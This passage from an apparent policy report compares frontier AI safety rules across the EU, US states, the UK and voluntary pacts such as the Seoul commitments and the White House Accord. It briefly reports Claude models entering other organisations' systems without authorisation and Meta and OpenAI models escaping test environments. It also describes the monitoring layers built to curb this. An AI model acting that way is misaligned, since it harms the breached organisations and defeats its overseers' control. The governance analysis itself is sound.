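In principle, separate laws let governments experiment. CSIS praises the American states as "laboratories of democracy", and they have tried and dropped several ideas, including SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. But this mostly showed what legislators and companies would accept, since SB 1047 never took effect. Illinois's audits will test a rule in practice from 2028. Even then, researchers will struggle to compare Illinois with California, because the same companies operate in both. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three state laws to work as a national standard. If so, researchers will have no companies outside the rules to compare against, though they can still learn what the audits cost and which faults auditors find.

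Differences in values are harder to resolve through negotiation. Bowen and Lölfing describe American AI rules as mostly protecting consumers from specific harms, while the EU also protects fundamental rights and democratic values. A duty to reduce large-scale manipulation fits the European approach but could conflict with American free-speech law. Governments may also disagree about how much risk to accept for faster progress. These differences matter much less for protecting model weights, because no government wants criminals to steal them.

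Large companies could shape a common standard to suit themselves, but they can also influence separate regimes. For example, they helped remove the audit requirement from New York's bill. With a common standard, they would have only one text to lobby over, and any change they won would apply in every jurisdiction. A common standard could also burden smaller companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that small start-ups unable to afford even a basic audit might not launch their products. A revenue exemption like California's reduces that risk, but it also exempts small companies with dangerous models.

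### The Brussels effect and co-evolution

The rules already resemble one another. One of the two main explanations is the "Brussels effect", legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for companies applying EU rules abroad. The EU market is too valuable to leave, and running one system worldwide is often cheaper than running two. Many companies responded to the EU's data protection law this way, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Similarly, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code's safety chapter may indicate which practices will shape global expectations.

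CSIS instead sees "coevolution", with the same people and companies shaping all the texts. It points out that Biden's order was the first internationally influential document on governing frontier AI, and that EU negotiators used its compute threshold as a benchmark.

The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Change | If the Brussels effect dominates | If co-evolution dominates |
|---|---|---|
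| The EU weakens its rules | Companies drop the extra work worldwide unless another law requires it | Practices survive where companies and experts still support them |
| The EU adds a strict duty | Companies apply it worldwide where separating markets is expensive | It spreads only if the shared network of companies and experts accepts it |
| The US overrides state laws with a weak federal one | Companies selling in Europe keep European standards at home | Support for the common practices weakens, and pressure on the EU grows |
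| The US passes a strong federal law | Europe changes little | Europe borrows from it at the next revision |

The history of the legal texts fits co-evolution better than a Brussels effect, which can't explain why California and New York took their compute threshold from Biden's revoked order instead of adopting the EU's lower one. A Brussels effect may still explain what companies do, particularly now that the European Commission can fine them.

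The case for common rules depends partly on whether a company can confine a duty to one market. After a data protection regulator took X to court, the company agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train Grok, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. That promise did not cover users elsewhere. But a company that stores one set of model weights for all its customers can't secure those weights only for its European customers. The results of a dangerous-capability test also apply to the model wherever the company sells it.

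In September 2026 Dario Amodei asked for outside evaluators and permission for companies to coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, noted that much of this had become law in Europe in August 2025, and that Amodei did not mention it. It is unclear whether Anthropic wants its rivals to bear duties that it already has in Europe, as the Brussels effect would suggest, or whether Amodei drew on ideas that the whole field shares.

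### What needs to be the same

Identical wording is most useful where regulators have to compare or combine information. They need the same method of counting training compute, and the same definition of a model version so that each can tell whether a test result applies to the model sold in its market. Incident reports should contain the same basic facts everywhere, and the theft of model weights should count as an incident even if no one has been hurt yet.

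Governments need to agree only on a minimum standard for securing model weights and testing for the most dangerous capabilities. If Illinois requires an audit and California does not, Californians may also benefit from the audit, and the company has to pay for only one. But a government that sets a lower minimum can put people in every country at risk.

Fines, whistleblower procedures, relief for small companies and the choice of agency that receives reports can all follow national law. Reporting deadlines can differ without much extra work if the reports must contain the same facts, because a company can prepare one report for the earliest deadline and send it to every agency. The EU can also keep its duties on manipulation and fundamental rights. These would require extra work from companies that sell there, but would not stop an American or British regulator from using the same results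 on weapons and cyberattacks.

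## Voluntary commitments as a shared text

Companies have already signed documents that contain part of a common minimum. The most influential is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul. No court can enforce them, but the EU and California have since adopted similarly worded rules that regulators can enforce.

A voluntary commitment usually becomes a reference point in stages. Companies sign a short text, and each publishes a document explaining how it will keep the commitment. Researchers and journalists compare these documents with the original text and each other, which shows what the documents normally contain and which companies have left something out. A legislature can then copy the wording, fairly confident that companies can comply because several already do. Companies that have made a promise in public also find it awkward to tell lawmakers that the same duty is unworkable.

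### One clause, from Seoul to California

The duty to publish a safety framework began as company practice. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. Each signatory of the Seoul text then promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

Each company sets its own thresholds for when a severe risk becomes intolerable, and promises not to develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the risk below them. CSIS counts the commitments among the two lightest of the nine frameworks it compared, and thinks they probably reflect negotiations with companies in the weeks before the summit.

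| Text | Who publishes | What becomes public | What the company may hold back | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Signatories | A safety framework for severe risks | Details that would increase risk, and commercial secrets whose disclosure would do more harm than good | Nobody |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Signatories with systemic-risk models | A summary, where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Details that would weaken safeguards, and commercial secrets | The AI Office, which also receives the full text |
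| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP with revenue over $500 million | The framework itself | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details, with a reason for each cut | The state Attorney General |

The clause on publishing safety frameworks took different forms in Europe and California. Under the European Code, the regulator sees the full framework and the public may see only a summary. California has no regulator that approves frameworks, so it relies more on public scrutiny and requires companies to post the document on their websites. SB 53's opening findings acknowledge that the major developers had already made publishing these frameworks an industry best practice, but state that their reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public.

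Companies also wrote proposals directly for lawmakers. According to CSIS, Anthropic offered a transparency proposal in 2025 that legislators could apply "at the federal, state, or international level". It appeared while the main state bills were under discussion. The Seoul text was therefore one source among several, and California might have required published frameworks without it.

The European Code kept the Seoul promise to stop, but California's SB 53 did not. Signatories of the Code agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable under criteria they have set in advance. SB 53 requires a company to describe its thresholds and safeguards, which is the part of the Seoul promise that burdens companies least, but it doesn't forbid the company to release a model that exceeds those thresholds.

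### Who signed at Seoul, and who reports to the OECD

Sixteen companies signed the commitments in Seoul and four joined later. They include the main American developers, Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI in China. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign. No statute on frontier AI applies to all the signatories, so the commitments cover companies that an agreement between the US, UK and EU might miss. But the text does not make anyone responsible for checking whether the companies keep their promises.

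The G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct has more official backing than the Seoul commitments, because the American, British and European authorities have all endorsed it as their own. The G7 governments and the EU adopted the code in October 2023. It lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, such as testing models, reporting their limits and protecting them from theft.

Instead of signing the Hiroshima code, companies can fill in a questionnaire that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, introduced in February 2025. The OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Because the questions are the same for everyone, the answers are easier to compare than twenty frameworks with different headings. However, the answers are self-reported, and the questionnaire also has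 to suit companies that train nothing near the frontier. It includes no promise to stop at a particular level of risk.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft and Amazon, which signed at Seoul, did not sign the accord.

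*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all three and makes sure that the company acts.

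The monitoring has to cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from breaking into systems on their own. This last item follows incidents at three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed models that got out of their test environments. The Seoul text, written two years earlier, contains no provision this specific.

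Some sources refer to a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" instead. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* uses this name for a four-point plan that the same six companies signed after the same White House meeting, and its points match the Accord's. When the administration set deadlines in December, some reports attached them to the Accord and others to the Joint Commitment. These are almost certainly two names for one document, so a company reported to have signed both has made only one set of promises.

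The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when officials met the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed, with SpaceX now named in place of xAI:

| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
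| Announce a dated roadmap for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of independent directors review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls these deadlines "binding" but says it is unknown what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan more accurately calls the pledges voluntary. The board review is weaker still, because each company only "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

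The Accord also sets no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet the deadline by hiring one on 31 December and giving it little to do. Illinois's audits start a year later, but its law requires the company to publish a summary of each one. The Accord's auditors report to the board, and none of the five deadlines requires the company to publish their findings.

This makes the Accord less useful than the Seoul commitments as a shared text. Outsiders will see whether a company has announced a roadmap, and perhaps whom it has hired. They may not learn whether the controls work, so they can't compare companies' performance, and a foreign regulator will have little to rely on. If the companies published even a short version of each audit, with its scope and the main faults found, the Accord would add something the Seoul text lacks.

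### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest text is British in origin and much more general. King Charles met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, developed ten principles with them in confidential talks and published the principles on 4 December. In Constantin's summary (*King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, 2026), they include caution at the frontier, human accountability where the stakes are highest, and AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design. The others range from the environment to education. The document also includes a request that developers address "potential existential risks", according to ABC News (*King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, 2026).

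It isn't clear that anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. But the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names these companies, along with Amazon, only as employers of people who contributed. OpenAI's George Osborne "welcomed" the principles there, but that doesn't commit OpenAI to them. Until a list of signatures is published, it is safer to call the companies contributors.

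The foundation says it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, and Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) notes that no body checks compliance. Each principle does come with "practical implications", one of which is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about their health, education or legal rights. A journalist could check whether a company meets that standard, but nobody could say with any confidence whether it had broken the principle that "prudence at the frontier is common sense".

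### How well companies have kept their promises

The simplest way to check whether companies kept the Seoul promise is to see whether they published a safety framework. By the end of 2025, METR had found published safety policies from twelve companies, all of them signatories, which is about three in five of those that signed. The twelve include nearly all the leading American developers. But the count includes both detailed and thin policies, and some were published late. xAI, for example, had only a draft at the time of the Paris summit and published the final version in August 2025.

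The most careful scoring covers an older set of promises, the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Seven companies agreed to them in July 2023, and nine more joined over the following year. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all sixteen companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 53%.

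Companies scored worst on securing their model weights. The average was 17%, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero and the other five averaging about 54%. A company that scored zero disclosed nothing that earned a point, but its weights may still be well protected, and companies have some reason to keep quiet about their defences. If governments want a common minimum to include weight security, someone has to inspect the defences in confidence, because public promises aren't enough to establish whether companies meet it.

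The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, is broader. For its December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers were in the D range. No company did better than a D on "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI much more capable than today's. The grades cover many things that no company promised, so a D doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment. But grades varied widely among companies that signed the same Seoul text, from a C+ for Anthropic to the D range for Meta and Zhipu.

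In a study associated with the Oxford Martin School's AI governance group, Lily Stelling and colleagues searched the frameworks and model documentation of more than a dozen companies for passages matching the safety measures in the third draft of the EU Code. For most measures, they found relevant quotations from at least five companies. This supports the view that the Code largely records what parts of the industry already claimed to do. But a relevant quotation may describe much less than the measure requires, and the researchers said they were not judging legal compliance.

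All these methods depend mostly on what companies write about themselves, so they miss internal failures. Duball describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models, months before the hack of the AI company Hugging Face that set off the latest push for safety rules. In company emails, executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without the right security checks. OpenAI had the highest score in the study by Wang and colleagues. Comparing its published policies with its promises would not have revealed the problem, but an auditor with access to staff and emails might have found it.

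### Anthropic's withdrawal

Companies can also change a promise once it becomes burdensome. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic said it would pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to make them safe. In February 2026 it withdrew that unilateral commitment, citing competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also committed to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models.

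The argument has some force, because a pause by one company among several probably delays a dangerous capability by months at most, and the company that pauses loses influence over how others handle it. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and a promise to stop is only useful if it holds when stopping puts the company at a disadvantage. Every other signatory could make the same argument, and if each company may continue because the others will, the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks exceed the company's own thresholds will never stop any of them.

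The withdrawal shows what legal backing adds. Because Anthropic signed the European Code, it still has to judge whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before going ahead with the model, and the AI Office can question that judgement. California's law would have required Anthropic to publish the new text within 30 days and justify it, but would not have prevented the change. A shared text could go a little further by requiring companies to give notice before weakening their frameworks, so that regulators can object while the old commitments still apply.

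### When a promise creates liability

Voluntary promises can have legal consequences. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, and investors can sue over false statements that matter to the value of their shares. A company that falsely advertises that it tests every model for a certain danger before release takes a legal risk, even if no AI law requires the test. This matters more as AI developers go public, because anything they say about safety in a prospectus is a statement to investors. Duball reports that Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock market listing.

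The protection is weakest when a promise is vague, because American courts generally treat broad, upbeat language as sales talk that no reasonable buyer relies on. A statement like "AI should serve humanity" can't turn out to be false in the way that "We will hire an external auditor by 31 December" can. Even the Accord's firmer wording is open to dispute. Mascellino gives the aim as stopping models from accessing systems in "unintended" ways, while the December statement says "unexpected". An intrusion that engineers had predicted but didn't want would be unintended but not unexpected.

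A company can also avoid liability by openly dropping a promise. Dropping a promise about future conduct does not by itself make it deceptive, provided the company meant it when making it and stops advertising it afterwards. Liability therefore discourages companies from lying about their safeguards more than from weakening them.

Someone also has to bring the case. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. Duball notes that Trump didn't mention the Federal Trade Commission, the agency with the most obvious power to act on a broken public promise. Private lawsuits may fill part of the gap, but they often rely on laws that don't concern broken promises. For instance, the class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack alleges a breach of California's law on unauthorised computer access, so the plaintiffs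 can pursue it without showing that OpenAI broke any promise.

### Promises between competitors

Companies that make promises jointly also risk breaking competition law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times their losses. EU and British competition law contain similar prohibitions.

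The antitrust risk depends on what the companies promise. If each agrees to publish a safety framework, it still decides alone what to build, when to release it and what to charge. If they agree to delay their next models, customers have less choice for longer, which is the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent. The plan for limits on pretraining loss described earlier falls between these cases. A company can safely adopt such a limit on its own, but a limit that binds it only if its rivals accept the same one looks much more like an agreement to restrict output.

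A safety motive is not a complete defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Informal government approval is not a complete defence either. In the *Socony-Vacuum* case (1940), the Court ruled that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that federal officials had known about it and gone along with it.

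The Accord's signatories therefore need to be careful, because they have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. Discussing how to test for a cyber capability carries fairly low legal risk, particularly if they publish the method and let other developers use it. They should not discuss prices, launch dates or planned training runs. EU law is more accommodating in principle, since it permits some agreements that restrict competition if their benefits outweigh the harm and reach consumers. But the companies have to judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, and a regulator may later disagree.

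The most straightforward solution to the antitrust problem is a law that imposes the same limit on every company. A company that obeys a statutory threshold is not colluding, and the law also binds rivals that would never have signed a voluntary commitment. Antitrust law leaves companies fairly free to promise transparency together, but it makes a joint promise to slow down hard to keep without government help.

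### Speed, and conversion into law

The best argument for voluntary texts is that companies and governments can agree on them quickly. The Seoul commitments gave companies nine months to write a framework, whereas the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect more than four years after the Commission first proposed the Act. The White House deadlines came about two months after the Accord. Companies and governments can also use a voluntary text to respond to a new danger, such as agents that break into other companies' systems, while legislators are still debating definitions.

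A quick promise is less helpful if it then takes the place of a law. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argues that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the Dumfries House Principles but made a related complaint, that companies can't go on acting as though they alone decide what happens. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more favourable. He considers the White House text in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

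The record so far suggests that voluntary commitments help bring about laws where a legislature already wants them. California and the EU turned company practice into legal duties within about 16 months of the Seoul summit. In 2023, the Biden administration announced that an executive order and bipartisan legislation would follow its voluntary commitments. Biden issued the order within months and Trump later revoked it, but Congress never passed the legislation.

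The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as "a start". But Trump still opposes federal legislation, and Duball reports that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, called consensus "elusive" and said technology had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms offered to the companies as "police yourselves". Democrats will control the next Congress, so the four layers could reappear in a bill, and the companies would then have to explain why they object to a duty they have already accepted.

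Britain has the least excuse for delay, because it co-hosted the summit that produced the Seoul commitments and companies have published safety frameworks for long enough to show that a duty to do so is practical. Parliament could require the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and give the AI Security Institute the full version. This would turn a promise most of them have already made into a legal duty, and bring British law close to the rules in California and the EU without copying either in full.

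## Legal and technical ways to connect different rules

If Parliament passed such a law, the largest developers would have to send their safety frameworks to one more government. Governments could reduce this repetition in four ways. One government can decide that another's rule is good enough, two can accept each other's audits and tests, several can cite the same technical standard in their laws, or their institutes can test a model together.

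| Arrangement | Who decides | Legal power needed | What the developer files | How it can collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The government that gives up its own filing | A clause in its law allowing the decision | Proof that it meets the other rule | A court annuls the decision, or the other government weakens its rule |
| Mutual recognition | Both governments | An international agreement, and domestic laws that give foreign results effect | One audit or test report | One side stops trusting the other's inspectors |
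| Shared standard | A standards body writes it, and each government cites it | A clause in each law giving the standard legal effect | Evidence that it follows the standard | The standard comes late, or governments cite different editions |
| Joint testing | The institutes, usually with the developer's consent | Permission to share confidential results | Access to the model | The developer or a government pulls out |

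### California's clause on federal rules

SB 53 already has a narrow equivalence clause for incident reporting. It allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer can then declare to the Office that it intends to follow the designated federal standards. As long as the developer meets them, California treats it as complying with the state's reporting rules.

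Because guidance documents qualify, the clause could make voluntary federal guidance binding. Suppose the Commerce Department published guidance asking developers to report incidents within ten days, and California designated it. A developer that had chosen to comply through that guidance and reported on day 12 would have broken California law, even though the state's ordinary deadline is 15 days.

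The clause covers only incident reporting, so the developer would still have to meet California's requirements for a safety framework and transparency reports. It also covers only federal documents, so the Office could not designate the European Code of Practice, even though the Code requires reports of more kinds of incident. There is no obvious federal document to designate yet either, since no federal frontier AI law requires incident reports.

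Even if there were a candidate federal rule, comparing it with California's could be difficult. A federal rule might cover stolen model weights before anyone is hurt but give developers 30 days to report. It would then be stricter than California's rule on scope but looser on timing, and SB 53 provides no method for weighing the two. The federal rule also wouldn't have to require that reports go to California. The Office could therefore be unaware of incidents at nearby companies, and its annual public summary, due from January 2027, covers only incidents it has reviewed.

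If the federal rule stops meeting the conditions, the Office must revoke the designation, and developers go back to the state's form. The legislature would have to amend SB 53 to accept European filings as well. It could probably do this alone, because the US Constitution restricts states' agreements with foreign governments, and a one-sided decision to accept a foreign form is not an agreement. A federal government hostile to state AI laws might still challenge the decision as interference in foreign policy.

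The AI Act has no procedure for declaring a foreign law on general-purpose models equivalent. A developer that hasn't signed the Code can offer its Californian framework as evidence of compliance, but the AI Office's decision applies only to that developer. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) recommends a British law that relies on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible and keeps a power to prevent harm directly in emergencies. This would suit Britain, which has expert testers and few frontier developers. Ministers would still have to decide which assurances are credible, and California provides little assurance because it doesn't approve the frameworks it receives.

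### The data-transfer decisions that the EU's top court struck down

Equivalence between EU and US rules has a troubled history. EU law lets companies send personal data abroad if the European Commission has decided that the receiving country protects the data adequately. In 2000 the Commission made such a decision for American companies that joined Safe Harbour, a scheme in which they certified their own compliance with a set of privacy principles. The US Federal Trade Commission could act against companies that failed to follow the principles as they had promised.

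Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook's transfers of personal data to the US after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance. In October 2015 the Court of Justice of the EU declared the Safe Harbour decision invalid. It held that a foreign country's data protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Safe Harbour failed this test because American security agencies could override its principles and Europeans had no legal remedy against them.

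Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbour in 2016. The US government gave written assurances about the limits of surveillance and appointed an ombudsperson to handle Europeans' complaints. In July 2020 the EU Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield too, because American law allowed more surveillance than was strictly necessary and the ombudsperson could not bind the intelligence agencies. More than 5,000 companies had joined, and the Court gave them no grace period. Many relied instead on standard contract terms approved by the European Commission, but had to check whether American law allowed the recipient to honour those terms.

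The current arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework of 2023, depends on an executive order in which Biden limited surveillance and set up a new review court. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework in September 2025, and the French politician who brought it appealed. A president could also end the framework by revoking the order, as Trump revoked Biden's order on AI.

Both schemes failed because of American surveillance law, which the participating companies could not change. Similarly, a frontier developer could comply fully with California's rules and still lose its simplified route to European compliance if Congress overrode those rules. It would need to keep a complete set of European compliance documents ready, much as the data exporters needed their contract terms.

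The comparison with data protection probably overstates the risk that a court would strike down an equivalence decision. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and any Facebook user could complain about a transfer of their data. It is less clear who could sue over a decision that Illinois's rules on biological weapons are good enough. An equivalence decision would be most vulnerable on manipulation and fundamental rights, which the American state laws don't cover. A decision limited to weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the security of model weights would be easier to defend than one covering all the EU's systemic-risk duties.

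### Aviation and the acceptance of foreign inspections

Mutual recognition has worked better in aviation. The US and the EU signed a safety agreement in 2008 that took effect in 2011. When Airbus wants to sell a new aircraft in America, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies the design and passes the application to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA then validates the European certificate instead of certifying the design from scratch.

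How much the FAA checks depends on the design. It accepts some parts and minor changes without a technical review. For a new aircraft, it focuses on features that are novel or unusual and on points where American and European rules differ. The authorities also assess each other's systems, and a joint board deals with disputes.

The Boeing 737 MAX showed how validating another regulator's certificate can fail. The FAA certified the aircraft in 2017 after leaving much of the detailed checking to Boeing employees, and EASA validated the certificate. Neither authority properly understood a flight-control system that could push the nose down if one sensor gave a faulty reading. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. EASA grounded the aircraft on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. It then did its own review and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, about two months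 after the FAA.

The agreement survived, partly because it always left each side free to act on an urgent danger. A similar agreement on AI would need to allow the same freedom, since accepting another country's inspection also means accepting its mistakes. Britain could accept an American test, but it has no emergency powers over models, so it could not legally stop the model if the test turned out to be wrong.

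Another problem is who would sign an agreement. The US federal government can make one with the EU, but it has no frontier AI statute under which it could certify a model or accept a European audit. Although Illinois has a frontier AI statute, it can't conclude a treaty. Congress would have to give a federal agency the power to certify models and accept foreign audits, and Parliament would have to do the same for a British agency.

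The governments would then need assessments similar enough for each to accept the other's. The AI Office could accept an Illinois audit as evidence that a company's procedures work, but not as a substitute for the outside model tests in the European Code. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes shared specifications for evaluations, evidence and evaluators' qualifications, so that governments can recognise one another's assessments where the requirements and methods are equivalent. Microsoft would save money under such a system, but requiring equivalent methods is sensible. Microsoft also argues for mandatory government testing before the most advanced models are released, which would place a burden on the company.

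### A technical standard that every law cites

Governments can also keep separate laws and refer to the same technical document in each. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a European standard published for this purpose gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the regulator must assume the company complies with the duties the standard covers unless it can show otherwise. The same standard would have a different effect in California, where SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice into their frameworks. Once a company writes that it follows a standard, California can fine it for not doing so.

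SB 53 also offers a way to bring a shared compute standard into state law. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider thresholds in international standards and align its recommendations with a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes. The legislature would still have to vote on any change.

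Formal standards for frontier models are at an early stage. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, such as assigning responsibilities and reviewing risks, and outside auditors can certify that the organisation meets them. It doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be. In Europe, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC has concentrated on high-risk systems. It fell so far behind that the EU cited missing standards as a reason to postpone its rules for those systems. Developers of general-purpose models still rely on the Code of Practice.

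Government institutes are moving faster on guidance for testing methods. In early 2026, CAISI sought public comment on draft practices for automated benchmark tests. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the international network of government AI institutes, followed in July. It covers tests that a computer runs and scores without a person judging each answer, often using another language model to score them. It is meant for outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

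In October, UK AISI said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it would work with developers on practices that could later inform formal technical standards, but that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised that UK AISI would publish details of "new international standards for discussion" before the G20 summit in Miami, due in mid-December (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants developers to be open about risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage those risks.

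An international standard normally takes years of drafting and voting by national bodies, so two weeks is only enough time to publish a proposal. The Miami document will probably be a draft that governments can comment on. It would help most if it first settled a few technical matters, such as how to count training compute or what a test report must contain, because institutes could use those answers before any legislature cited them.

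### Joint tests by government institutes

Institutes can cooperate without waiting for a standard or a treaty, as long as they have access to a model and permission to share what they find. The AI Act allows the European Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements, so it could share results from tests ordered by the AI Office with UK or US regulators.

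In 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published a joint report. Each used its own set of cyber tasks. The model solved 32.5% of the American institute's tasks, against 35% for the best comparison model, and 36% of the British institute's apprentice-level tasks, against 29% for the best comparison model. Whether the model appeared to be an advance on its rivals therefore depended on which institute's results one read.

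The wider network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator. The network has run three joint exercises.

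| Exercise | Design | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, made-up answers and several languages | Small differences in method, and in how the host had compressed the model to run faster, could change the results |
| February 2025 | Singapore led tests of two open-weight models in ten languages, with over 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards | Safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and automated scorers were not equally reliable across languages |
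| July 2025 | Singapore led tests of AI agents on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and Britain led tests on cybersecurity | The organisers studied how to test agents and did not try to rank the models |

*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the network's page on the July exercise, defines agents as systems that plan a course of action, use tools and carry out tasks. They are harder to test than chatbots because evaluators must examine what an agent did along the way. For example, an agent might leak a customer's bank details while completing a harmless task.

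The exercises were useful practice, but none produced a result that a regulator had agreed to accept. The network's members still disagree about basic questions. After their December 2025 meeting, UK AISI reported that members agreed evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but had not settled how to do it. This matters for recognition because a developer may sell the same model with different tools and safeguards in different countries. The members' aims also differ. CAISI (2026) said it would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for better measurement. That is normal for a government body, but it makes the network less likely to become a neutral certifier.

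### One file for several regulators

Regulators could spare developers much of the duplicated work by agreeing on the layout of a common file. Each regulator could judge the file under its own law, without recognising the others' decisions. The hypothetical company with a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would prepare one file with five parts. Regulators would get the full version, and the public would get a redacted one.

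The compute estimate should list its components as well as a total, because laws differ in what compute they include. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate private training data. Under the European Commission's method, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. California's SB 53 doesn't mention generated data, so the developer could argue that its total is 9 × 10²⁵ and that the law doesn't apply. A list of components would let both regulators check the total without asking for a new estimate. The developer should also state its method and margin of error.

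The safety framework would cover the ten topics in the state laws and add the European Code's requirement to set acceptable levels of risk in advance. Where the laws differ, it should follow the strictest wording, such as New York's requirement for detail.

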